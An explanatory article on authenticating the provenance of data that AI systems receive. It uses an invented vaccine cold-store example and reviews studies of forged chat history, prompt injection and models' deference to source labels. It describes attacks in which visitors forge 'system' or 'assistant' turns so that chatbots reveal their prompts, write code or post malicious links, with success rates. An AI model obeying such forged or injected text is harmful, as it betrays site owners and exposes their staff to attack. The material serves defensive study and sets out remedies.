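# Provenance and Authentication of Data Fed to AI Systems

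## What does it mean to authenticate the data an AI system receives?

An AI system works on data from outside sources, such as a user's question, a web page fetched by a search tool, or a thermometer reading. The provenance of a piece of data is its history: who or what produced it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. Authenticating data means checking a claim about that history against evidence. Engineers worked out most of the vocabulary long before language models existed. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, defines data origin authentication as "the corroboration that the source of data received is as claimed."

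Under that definition, authentication requires a claim and corroboration from somewhere other than the claim. AI systems have many claims but less corroboration. A provenance label is a statement of origin attached to data, such as "source: hospital database", and it counts as a label whether or not anyone has checked it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what AI agents read and do, and found little reporting of records with protection against tampering. They gathered the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so the finding may not hold for the whole field.

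### The vaccine shipment

One invented example runs through everything that follows. A distributor of vaccines uses an AI agent (a language model that can call other software and act on the results) to decide whether a shipment may leave the cold store. The shipment waits in refrigerator number 17. The vaccine must stay between 2 and 8 °C, and if it has been colder or warmer at any point, the agent should hold the shipment back. For its decision the agent receives this record:

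`device: fridge-17, temperature: 4.1, verified: true`

At face value, the record supports release, but its three fields contain no time, no unit, no shipment number, and no value that only fridge-17 could have computed. Anyone could have typed the last field, "verified: true", and it does not show who verified what. The record also does not show how it reached the agent.

### Six routes, and who can write the label on each

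| Route | What arrives | Who can write the label |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Text and files that come with a request | The caller, meaning the program or person that sends the request |
| Resent conversation history | Earlier turns, including the model's own replies | The caller's software, which stores the turns and sends them again |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from websites, mailboxes or document stores | The document's author, anyone who can edit the store, and the software that fetches the passage |
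| Tool results | Output of a program that the agent called | The tool's operator, anyone whose content the tool passes on, and the software that connects the tool to the model |
| Sensor readings | Measurements from a device | The device, and every gateway and database between it and the model |
| Training data | Text, images and other material used to build the model | Whoever published the item, and whoever assembled the dataset |

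Wang and colleagues also count an agent's stored memories and messages from other agents as its inputs. For present purposes, a stored memory is like re-sent history that lasts longer, and a message from another agent is like a tool result.

An application often knows which account sent a user message, but that does not establish where the data in the message came from. If a warehouse worker pasted the vaccine record into a chat window, the login would correctly identify the worker but would not show that the temperatures in the record came from a refrigerator.

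Newcomers tend to overlook conversation history as a route by which unauthenticated data can reach a model. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so someone has to send the conversation again each time. *Using the Messages API*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers to send the full history with every request and adds that earlier turns need not have come from Claude. Developers use invented replies to show the model what a good answer looks like. The role name "assistant" on a past reply is therefore a label that the caller writes. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) describes eight chatbot plugins, on about 8,000 sites, that accept the history from a visitor's browser without checking it, which lets visitors write the assistant's past replies. The server can also tamper with the history. The threat model in *VCT* (2026), a design for conversation records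 that outsiders can verify, includes a dishonest server that forges or deletes what the user wrote.

Anthropic has begun to check one part of the conversation history that callers send back to its models. The models return their reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller includes in the next request. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* described a signature on each block that the company's servers use to verify that Claude generated it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds a second test, which requires the block to return with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that produced it. A genuine block in an edited conversation passes the first test but fails the second. The second test applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts opened since August 31,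 2026. Anthropic aims to stop outsiders from extracting the reasoning to train other models. A developer can still send an edited history and have the servers drop the affected blocks, so the check does not in general show that an "assistant" turn is real. Anthropic also offers a test version of a service that keeps the conversation on its own servers, so the caller does not have to resend it until the thread expires, five minutes after the last request.

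Retrieved documents bring in text from people who have no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate could just as easily have added a line about where the CV came from.

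The machine that delivers a tool result or sensor reading may only be relaying it, even though machine delivery makes the data look more official. A reading from fridge-17 might pass through a controller, a gateway, a database and a monitoring program before the agent sees it, and any of the four can label a number "fridge-17". *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) uses a threat model that fits many deployments, in which the system prompt is trusted but an attacker can write to part of the agent's memory and influence part of what the tools return.

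Training data have to be tracked from the moment someone collects them. After training, an item survives only as small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, so there is no record to inspect when the model answers. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide to safeguards, also starts origin tracking at collection.

### Five questions about one record

For the distributor, asking whether a record is authentic means asking at least five separate questions, and it can have a good answer to one and a bad answer to another.

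Data are authentic if they come from the party they are said to come from. For example, the number 4.1 attributed to fridge-17 is authentic only if it came from that refrigerator, and not from the one beside it or from a clerk.

Integrity is the property that data have not changed since a given moment. It fails if fridge-17 sends a reading of 9.4 and someone at the gateway replaces it with 4.1. Shirey links integrity closely to origin, because nobody can confirm the source of a data unit that has since been altered. In the glossary, integrity covers only whether the values have stayed constant, not what they represent or whether their source deserves trust.

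Data can come from the stated source, unaltered, and still be out of date. Fridge-17 may have produced the 4.1 reading last Tuesday, before a power cut, and somebody may be sending that record again. Shirey warns that data with a proven origin "may have originated at any time in the past."

Authenticating data also involves checking that it is complete. Suppose a refrigerator logs its temperature every ten minutes, and the six readings between two and three in the morning, all near 11 °C, never reach the AI agent. Every reading that does arrive is genuine and unaltered, but the log as a whole is misleading. Shirey therefore distinguishes the integrity of a single packet from that of a stream, where the receiver must also detect deletions, insertions and changes of order. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that a consistent log shows only that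 the later version extends an earlier version that the verifier kept. The log may still omit events that were never entered, and a newer version may exist.

Authenticated data can still be false. The probe in fridge-17 may rest against the cooling element while the vaccine on the top shelf sits at 10 °C. The device, reading, time and log would all pass authentication, but the shipment would be spoiled. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), which proposes rules for what an agent with long-term memory may assert, explicitly rejects inferring that data is true because it is authenticated. Nor does a true reading have to be authentic, since a clerk who invents a reading of 4.1 °C may happen to be right.

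### The tools

Cryptography offers a few tools for the first four questions. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, whether one reading or ten years of logs, into 256 bits, and changing 4.1 to 4.2 gives a completely different result. A cruder check, such as Shirey's example of a single parity bit, catches an odd number of flipped bits but misses any even number. In practice, nobody can find a change to the data that leaves its cryptographic hash the same. But a hash uses no secret, so somebody who alters the record can compute a new hash and send that along. A hash therefore protects the record only if the receiver got the hash by a route that the attacker could not write to.

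A message authentication code closes that gap with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short code from the data and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation. If the two codes match, the data are unchanged and came from someone who holds the key. But the distributor's server holds the same key as fridge-17, so it could have made the code itself. If a health inspector suspects the distributor, a match would not prove that the data came from fridge-17.

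A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key, and only someone who holds it can compute the signature for given data. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not create one. The inspector can now verify a reading from fridge-17 without being able to forge one. Strictly, a valid signature shows only that the private key was used, so if a thief copies the key out of the refrigerator, the thief's records will verify as well.

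A public key is only a number, so the distributor needs some reason to think that it belongs to fridge-17. A certificate provides that reason. It is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party or device. According to the glossary of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, the signature generally comes from a trusted third party called the certification authority. Checking that signature requires the authority's own public key, which may have a certificate too. This chain ends at a trust anchor, a key or authority that the verifier accepts without further proof. For example, the trust anchor could be the refrigerator manufacturer's key, which the distributor's engineers installed by hand. Accepting that key depends on a person's decision to trust the manufacturer, since no calculation can justify it.

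An authority sometimes has to revoke a certificate before it expires, such as when a key leaks. Verifiers then stop accepting signatures that rely on that certificate. The authority usually announces revocations in a signed list, which the glossary of IDESG, an American body for online identity standards, describes. A verifier that never fetches the list will keep accepting readings that a thief signs with the leaked key.

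A nonce, a random number used once, lets a verifier check that data is fresh. In the exchange IDESG describes, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the other side combines it with a secret and replies. In the cold store, the distributor's server would send a new random number, and fridge-17 would sign that number together with the current temperature. The server would reject a copy of Tuesday's reply because it contains Tuesday's number.

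A nonce requires someone to ask. For a log that a device writes without prompting, sequence numbers and hash chains do similar work. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply both to the information an agent accumulates as it works. Each new state gets a hash computed over the previous hash, the signature on the request, and the result:

H(n+1) = SHA-256( H(n) ‖ signature ‖ result )

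where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Because every hash depends on the one before, removing or inserting an entry in the middle makes all the later hashes come out wrong. Cutting entries off the end does not. A shortened chain is still a valid chain, and a verifier will notice the loss only by knowing from elsewhere how long the chain should be. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their full system caught every attack they tried, with no false alarms, but they chose the attacks, and Rajagopalan works for the company whose platform they built it on.

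None of these tools can check whether the reading is true, because they all compute over the digits "4.1" and don't measure the air inside the refrigerator.

### Why the model cannot run the check itself

A language model can't be relied on to interpret the signed record itself, because it receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, short pieces of text represented as numbers. Leong describes the system prompt, memory and tool outputs as entering the model in a single such sequence. David C writes that inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'."

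The sequence contains markers that show where a user's turn or a tool's output begins. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), these markers are also tokens, and hostile content can imitate them. Leong notes that in a real deployment the host software assigns the roles, and an attacker who can only write content does not control that assignment. In that case, the protection comes from the host software rather than the markers.

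A language model predicts the next token without looking up a key or checking a signature. If a record's signature appears in the prompt, the model receives a long string of meaningless characters, and a valid signature looks like an invalid one. Even if the model could do the arithmetic, it would need the right public key, and if the key arrived in the same text as the record, whoever forged the record could have supplied it. An agent can call a program that verifies signatures, which is a sensible design, but the result comes back as more text and is only as reliable as the channel that delivers it.

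*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) limits its argument to models that process everything through one shared pipeline. It leaves out designs with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or with fixed barriers between the two. Such a design could preserve a mark of which channel the data came through, but something would still have to check the key before the data entered the trusted channel.

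Kawada and Kellis (2026) distinguish three kinds of provenance in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. Claimed provenance is the origin stated in the text itself. Role-based provenance is the position a message occupies in the conversation format. Authenticated provenance is origin established outside the text, for example by a message authentication code that software checks before the model processes anything. The fridge-17 record, as it stands, has only claimed provenance. If the host places the same line in the slot for tool results, the record gains role-based provenance, even though its text is unchanged and nobody has contacted the refrigerator.

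## Why can a label written by the caller not prove where data came from?

Suppose the distributor's server receives the fridge-17 record twice. On Monday the refrigerator sends it. On Tuesday a warehouse manager, who would rather not write off a spoiled shipment, types it at his desk. Both times the server gets the same characters:

`device: fridge-17, temperature: 4.1, verified: true`

If the server has only the record to go on, it must base its decision on the characters in that record. A program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and a language model, which picks its words partly at random, gives the same odds of each output. Because Monday's and Tuesday's records are identical, any rule must accept both or reject both, and even a better model could not tell them apart.

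The argument holds only if a dishonest caller can send the same bytes as an honest one about as easily. If genuine records contained a password that the manager didn't know, he could not have typed Tuesday's record. But he could copy the password after seeing any one of those records. A message authentication code or a digital signature avoids this problem because the sender uses the secret without sending it.

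Kawada and Kellis state formally that if a text has a positive probability of arriving from either of two origins, nobody can identify its origin from the text. They conclude that when a system gives extra weight to text labelled as tool output, as language models tend to do, anyone who can write the label can get that extra weight for their own text.

A natural response is to ask for more fields:

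`device: fridge-17, temperature: 4.1, verified: true, official: yes, confidence: 0.98, verified_by: quality department, sha256: 9f2c...`

The manager can write all of these too. He made up the confidence score, and the quality department never saw the record. The hash will match because he computed it from his own forgery. Even a field called "signature" adds nothing if the server only checks that it is filled in.

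Han (2026) writes in *The Envelope Layer* that "a provenance claim is part of the content, not a proof of the content." Han studied A2A, a protocol that lets one AI agent send tasks to another. The evidence of the sender's identity travels in the header of the web request, outside the message. A claim in the message about who sent it is not cryptographically tied to that evidence, so an attacker can forge the claim as easily as the "From" line of an email.

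### The argument in numbers

Suppose the distributor knows from past audits that 80% of the records it receives are genuine, and that 99% of genuine records carry a certain field. Let f be the share of forged records that carry the same field. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a record with the field is genuine:

P(genuine | field) = (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × f)

For "verified: true", f is also 0.99, since forgers copy what genuine records look like. For a valid signature, suppose f is 0.01. Out of 1,000 records, 800 of them genuine, the distributor would see this:

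| Field | Genuine records with it | Forged records with it | Probability genuine if present | Probability genuine if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "verified: true" | 792 of 800 | 198 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Valid signature | 792 of 800 | 2 of 200 | 0.997 | 0.04 |

The label doesn't change the distributor's estimate of the probability that the data is genuine, which stays at 0.8. A valid signature cuts the chance of accepting a forgery from one in five to about one in 400, and a missing signature is a strong warning that the data may be forged.

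Nearly all of that gain comes from the low value of f. If every genuine record carried a valid signature, instead of 99%, the result would still round to 0.998. If one forged record in ten carried a valid signature, the result would fall to 0.975. If forgers had the key and signed as reliably as the refrigerator does, it would return to 0.8.

In practice nobody guesses a signature, so f depends on how likely it is that a thief has copied the private key or that someone has tricked the signer. For example, a technician with access to the refrigerator's controller could feed it a false 4.1, which it would sign without the key leaving the device. A longer key or a newer algorithm would prevent neither theft nor trickery. Kawada and Kellis treat the chance of a valid code from the wrong origin as negligible, which is right as long as the writer doesn't have the key.

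A label can carry some information for a while. If only 60% of forgers write "verified: true", its presence raises the probability that the data is genuine from 0.8 to about 0.87. But once the distributor starts to release shipments based on the label, forgers have a reason to add it, and it stops being informative. Stylistic clues, such as readings that look too smooth, also stop helping once forgers learn to imitate genuine readings.

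*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* takes from statistics a formula for the smallest error any rule can achieve. When the two origins are equally common, this error is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two origins in the probability of any one event. For a field that is either present or absent, TV is the difference between the shares of data from each origin that contain the field. For "verified: true", TV is 0, so the best rule is wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss. For the signature, TV is 0.98, so the best rule is wrong 1% of the time.

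### Website chatbots that accept any history

Yigitcan Kaya and five colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara found widely used software that trusts labels of this kind. Their study, *When AI Meets the Web*, covers 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot running on a commercial language model. Seven are for WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, and ten work on any site. The team searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces each plugin leaves in a page's code, and found 10,417 sites using them. They then installed every plugin on their own test site, connected it to an OpenAI model, and inspected the network traffic as they chatted with the bot.

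Fourteen of the plugins, including the eight that accept unchecked history, use ordinary web requests, which are each handled without any record of earlier ones. The eight rely on the visitor's browser to store the conversation and send all or part of it back with each new message. The count of about 8,000 affected sites includes every site whose page contains code from one of these eight plugins. When the team checked 200 sites from the full list by hand, only 125 had a working chatbot, so the number open to attack was probably well below 8,000.

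Later papers sometimes report these numbers ambiguously. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) refers to "eight of seventeen third-party chatbot plugins serving over ten thousand websites", which could mean that the eight plugins alone served that many sites, but the figure covers all 17.

Seven of the eight plugins accept forged messages in both the "assistant" and "system" roles, and the eighth accepts them only in the "assistant" role. Forged system messages are the more serious problem because that role normally holds the site owner's instructions, which AI companies train their models to put above anything a visitor types. This training relies on other software to keep visitors out of the system role. None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in the site owner's dashboard, so an owner could not have found the attack there.

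Kaya and colleagues tried the attack on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin. They tried to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which models usually don't do. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. The team had no copies of the real prompts, so they judged by hand whether a reply looked like one. The forged messages also contained detailed instructions that the plain request lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forged role.

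Their laboratory tests separate the two. The team built a chatbot that sold water bottles, ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and sent it nearly the same attack text in different message roles. The three goals were to extract the system prompt, to make the bot write computer code, and to make it post a malicious link to the company's staff on Slack. Only the five OpenAI models accept extra system messages mid-conversation, so they allow the cleanest comparison. Each figure below is the share of 50 runs in which the attack succeeded.

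| Goal | Owner's instructions | Forged as system | Forged as assistant | Sent as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the prompt | Loose | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Reveal the prompt | Strict | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Reveal the prompt | Strict, coding banned | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Write code | Loose | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Write code | Strict | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Write code | Strict, coding banned | 24% | 0% | 0% |
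| Post the link | Loose | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Post the link | Strict | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Post the link | Strict, coding banned | 60% | 36% | 2% |

With loose instructions, the request for code failed in all 50 runs when it came from the user and succeeded in 49 when the role name was "system". Over the whole study, the estimated advantage from a forged history was three- to eightfold.

The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4.1 revealed its prompt every time under either forged role, while o4-mini never did. Google's Gemini models posted the malicious link in every run when the request came in an ordinary user message, so forging a role gave the attacker no advantage on that task. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well resist better. But the check is missing from the plugin, so a newer model would still receive a role name that the visitor wrote.

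Many AI services, not just website plugins, accept whatever conversation history the client sends, and a forged history can get most leading models to break their safety rules, according to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (March 2025). Microsoft proposes two remedies. The service can keep the history on its own server, so the client sends only the new message and cannot alter earlier turns. Or the service can sign the history with a secret key, let the client store it, and check the signature when the history comes back. Kaya and colleagues recommend the same two remedies.

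If the service stores the conversation on its server or signs it, the argument no longer applies, because a visitor can't submit an invented history that looks real. Storing conversations on the server uses memory and makes it harder to spread requests over many machines. Signing avoids most of these drawbacks, but the signature should cover the whole conversation. If the service signed each message separately, a visitor could still drop or reorder genuine messages, or add some from another conversation.

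Neither remedy works in every case. People who run an open model on their own computer control everything that goes into it, and Microsoft sees no complete fix for this short of redesigning the model's input to accept signatures. Some developers also have good reasons to edit the history. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2024, and by December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to the server. The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some of its customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery but remains vulnerable.

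### What labels are still good for

Working systems use unchecked labels every day, mostly without trouble, partly because most callers are honest. In a cold store where nobody gains from a forgery, the likely problem is a mix-up, such as a technician copying a configuration file and forgetting to change the device name. If that affects one record in 500, the label "fridge-17" is right 99.8% of the time, which makes it useful evidence. But that rate depends on the people and machines in that cold store, and it no longer applies once a spoiled shipment gives someone a reason to lie. The distributor can't tell from the records that this has happened.

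Labels also help software decide how to treat data and help engineers find faults afterwards. If a hundred absurd temperatures all carry the name of one gateway, engineers can check that gateway first. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, labels every value with the place where it entered the system, such as the operator, a trusted sensor or the camera. Rules then determine which sources may set which fields, so words that the camera reads off a sign cannot change the robot's destination. The system also logs the labels, so engineers can later see which source tried to change what. These labels can support a security rule because the robot's own software assigns them by point of entry, and nothing written on the sign can alter them.

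If a caller labels its own text as untrusted, the server can accept the label, because a liar gains little by asking for less authority. The server should not believe a caller that asks for more. A false claim can still do harm when it leads to more caution. In the cold store, for example, a competitor might forge a reading of 11 °C to make the distributor hold back good vaccine.

Han also defends labels up to a point. In Han's experiments, a firm warning that incoming messages were untrusted made models less likely to go along with an attack, though a forged header weakened this effect. Han writes that the receiver needs authentication from outside the text, such as a verified channel or a signed message, to turn a label's claim into evidence.

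The objection is strongest when the receiver knows who the caller is and can hold them liable. Some platforms already supply that identity. *ROPE* (2026), a defence against instructions that attackers hide in an agent's data, relies on services that stamp each entry with a verified sender, as some email systems do. An attacker can still add an entry, but ROPE assumes it will carry the attacker's own identity.

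Suppose a contractor runs the cold store, logs in with its own account, and has signed a contract that penalises false records. The server now has evidence that the contractor, rather than an anonymous caller, said the reading came from fridge-17. But the refrigerator itself is still unauthenticated, and the contractor may have got the number from a gateway that somebody else had tampered with.

The contractor can still send the same bytes whether or not they are true, but a lie now costs more. If releasing a spoiled shipment would save the contractor €40,000, and audits catch one lie in ten, a contractor who cares only about money will be honest if the penalty is above €400,000. In the Bayesian example, liability might raise the starting figure from 0.8 to 0.98 by reducing the number of forgeries. The label "verified: true" would still appear on 99% of genuine and 99% of forged records,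 so reading it would leave the figure at 0.98. The extra confidence comes from the contract and the audits, and it is only as good as they are. They do not protect against a stolen login, a lie that no audit could catch, or a contractor with no money to pay the penalty. They also do not stop a properly identified party from misleading people within the law, as *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) points out about publishers whose origin a platform records correctly.

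Assigning liability also requires evidence that an outsider would accept, because either side may have a motive to falsify the record. The threat model in *VCT* includes both dishonest servers and users who invent context to blame a server for a bad answer. If the only proof that the contractor sent the 4.1 reading is a line in the distributor's database, the contractor can say the distributor wrote that line. The contractor would find it much harder to deny sending a request signed with its private key, which the distributor does not hold.

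## How do language models respond to source labels they cannot check?

A source label can change a language model's answer even when anyone could have written the label and it therefore proves nothing about the text's origin. Researchers measure this effect by changing only the label on a piece of text.

### A wrong answer from "a subject expert"

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model answered every question in 11 versions, for a total of 220,000 answers. One version had no added text, and one added a harmless sentence about the question coming from an evaluation set. Four versions each attributed a particular wrong option to a different source: a subject expert, most people who saw the question, another AI assistant, or a student. Three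 more attributed the same wrong option to a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The last two attributed the right option to an expert or a majority.

A model that picks the named wrong option may have been about to pick it anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore count only switches from a correct answer:

switch rate = (answers that moved from the right option to the named wrong one) / (valid answers to questions the model got right without the added sentence)

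GPT-5.4 picked the named wrong option in 21.4% of valid answers, averaged over the four kinds of source, but its switch rate, which includes the correction, was only 10.1%.

Across all models and languages, the sentence about an expert produced a switch rate of 41.1%, against 12.5% for the sentence about a majority. The models differed a great deal, as these switch rates show:

| Model | AI assistant | Student | Majority | Expert | Source "correct 20%" | "Correct 50%" | "Correct 90%" |
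|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Answers attributed to an expert influenced every model the most. In one logic question, GPT-5.4 correctly translated "Leo is taller than Cathy" into symbols and kept its answer when a wrong option was attributed to another AI assistant. When the same option was attributed to an expert, GPT-5.4 switched to it, even though that formula makes Cathy the taller one. Stating a source's reliability had a large effect on Gemma, some effect on Claude, and hardly any on GPT-5.4. Qwen followed a source described as wrong four times out of five about as often as one described as right nine times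 out of ten.

The test's artificial conditions probably affect the size of these numbers. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't express doubt or ask who the expert was. Ravikiran and Vohra also switched off extended reasoning where they could, whereas many deployed agents reason before they act. They didn't report how often the harmless sentence moved a correct answer to the same wrong option, so a rate like Claude's 1.3% may be due to chance. The gap of nearly 29 points between expert and majority is much harder to attribute to chance. That comparison is also the fairest, because in English both sentences use "chose", while the student's uses "guessed".

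A model's first correct answer may also have been a lucky guess, and labels have the most influence where the model is weakest. On English questions that the other three models all got right, the switch rate across the four kinds of source was 6.6%, compared with 27.8% on those they all missed. Three of the four models switched less on the English questions, which were also easier, than on the Indian-language questions combined.

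A source's job title does not sway every model. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models that answer questions about scans. They altered one clinical detail in a model's own written reasoning, then showed the model the altered text under different labels. MedGemma changed its answer in 46.1% of cases when the text was attributed to "a senior radiologist" and in 42.5% when it was attributed to "a medical student". For LLaVA-Med the figures were 26.8% and 25.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. LLaVA-Med changed its answer more often, in 38.0% of cases, when the text appeared under the plain heading "Evidence:".

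In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models moved one to two points on the study's scale towards clearly false claims when the World Health Organization was the stated source. But when claims were absolutist, a more prestigious source pushed all four models further away from them.

### The same sentence as a reference and as an example

Applications that feed documents to a model often put a short heading above each one, such as "Reference:" or "Example:". Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested whether the choice of heading matters. They added a false statement of the form "The answer is (B)", with the text of that option, to 500 exam questions and changed only the heading. Without the statement, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly. With it, the model gave the false answer 80.2%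 of the time under "Reference:" and 11.4% of the time under "Example:". Four models saw three of the conditions in identical form:

| Model | Correct without the statement | False answer under "Instruction:" | False answer with no heading | False answer under "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 74.8% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 81.2% | 61.0% | 7.8% |
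| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 85.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |

These rates include questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so they are not comparable with Ravikiran and Vohra's. A model that answers B under "Instruction:" may also be following what it reads as an order. That explanation works less well for "Reference:", which gives no order. Llama-3-8B gave the false answer 88.4% of the time under the made-up word "Zorple:", slightly more often than under "Instruction:", so the heading does not need to mean anything to have this effect.

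The gap between the two labels is smaller when the false answer appears in what looks like an ordinary passage. In that setting, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 39.4% of the time under "Reference:" and 23.2% under "Example:". This is closer to how a document reaches an agent, so the 16-point gap is probably a better guide to practice than the 69-point one. The effect is still large, and a developer may have chosen the label only to keep the prompt neat.

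### Well-known names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, February 2026) reports tests of how 12 models from six providers respond to the names of real publishers and shops. The researchers gave a model two news stories with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet's name, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. They ran similar comparisons for research papers and online shops. Most of the larger models consistently chose certain names, and they largely agreed on which.

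Khan and colleagues then asked models to choose one of three articles about the same news event. The articles were real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices tended to follow the names, and the models still picked right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and in some cases it strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

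The models in that study were mostly small, and none was newer than 2025. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models, including several from 2026, as they searched the live web for products, hotels and research papers. The team matched items that met the same requirements, since different shops sell different things, and rotated the order of the results. Every model still preferred some websites and avoided others in all three areas.

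A model's preference for certain sites could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues paired items so that one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the model picked exactly one of the two. The typical model picked the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. It picked the worse item 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference about either site.

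Researchers swapped the displayed sources within matched pairs of items, leaving titles and descriptions unchanged, to separate the effect of the source name from that of the item itself. Models chose the same products more often under a preferred shop's name, with increases ranging from 19.2 percentage points (GPT-5.4-nano) to 64.7 points (Llama-4-Maverick). The effect was 8.8 to 21.4 points for research papers and 2.5 to 24.1 points for hotels, where the smallest differences could be due to chance. In most models, nearly all of the effect came from the web address alone.

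Song and colleagues noticed that agents filled gaps with assumptions about the shop. If the shopper set a maximum price and a listing gave none, an agent might pick a preferred shop's product on the grounds that the shop is usually cheap. The team tried three remedies on five models. They added the same acceptable price to both listings. They told the model that the web address has no relation to the price. Or they told it that the avoided shop is usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product:

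| Model | No remedy | Price added | Told "no relation" | Told "other shop is cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the missing fact helped every model, but only a little where the preference was strongest: Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred shop about 94% of the time. Telling models to ignore the shop did almost nothing, and Khan and colleagues found the same for news. A prompt seems better at giving a model something new to weigh than at making it disregard a name. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to focus on price, it chose the cheapest seller on Amazon 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. The "other shop is cheap" remedy also gives the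 model something new to weigh, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer must already know which shop the model avoids.

### Correct labels that a model does not respect

The labels discussed so far have been false or irrelevant. The pilot experiment in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* tests, on a small scale, whether a model relies on the right source when labels are accurate and it has a clear rule about which sources take priority. Each of the 32 invented cases has a simple yes/no question, such as whether a person has agreed to register for something, and an original record that settles the answer. The researchers then added one or five copies of an assistant's summary that contradicts the record and includes a request to use the summary's conclusion. The system prompt instructed the model to give priority to original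 statements and records.

Each question ran twice, with the answer options in both orders, which gives 64 answers per condition:

| How the model saw the records | Correct with no false summary | With one copy | With five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source labels | 37 of 64 | 36 | 28 |
| Correct source labels | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Software removed the summaries first | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Correct labels helped as long as nothing contradicted the record. With five labelled summaries, the score fell to 32 of 64, which is chance level, although each summary was labelled as written by an assistant and derived from the same original record. When software removed the summaries, the score stayed at 45 because the model saw the same input each time. It did not reach 64 because keeping false text out does not help a model understand the text that remains.

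The pilot is weak evidence about larger systems. Its model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has about half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Swapping the order of the two options also changed the model's answer in 19 of the 32 cases. The pilot does show that a model can receive a correct label and an explicit rule for using it and still not follow the rule.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models internally represent the role of a piece of text, such as user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. They placed identical web passages in each role and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the differences in activations that the role markers caused.

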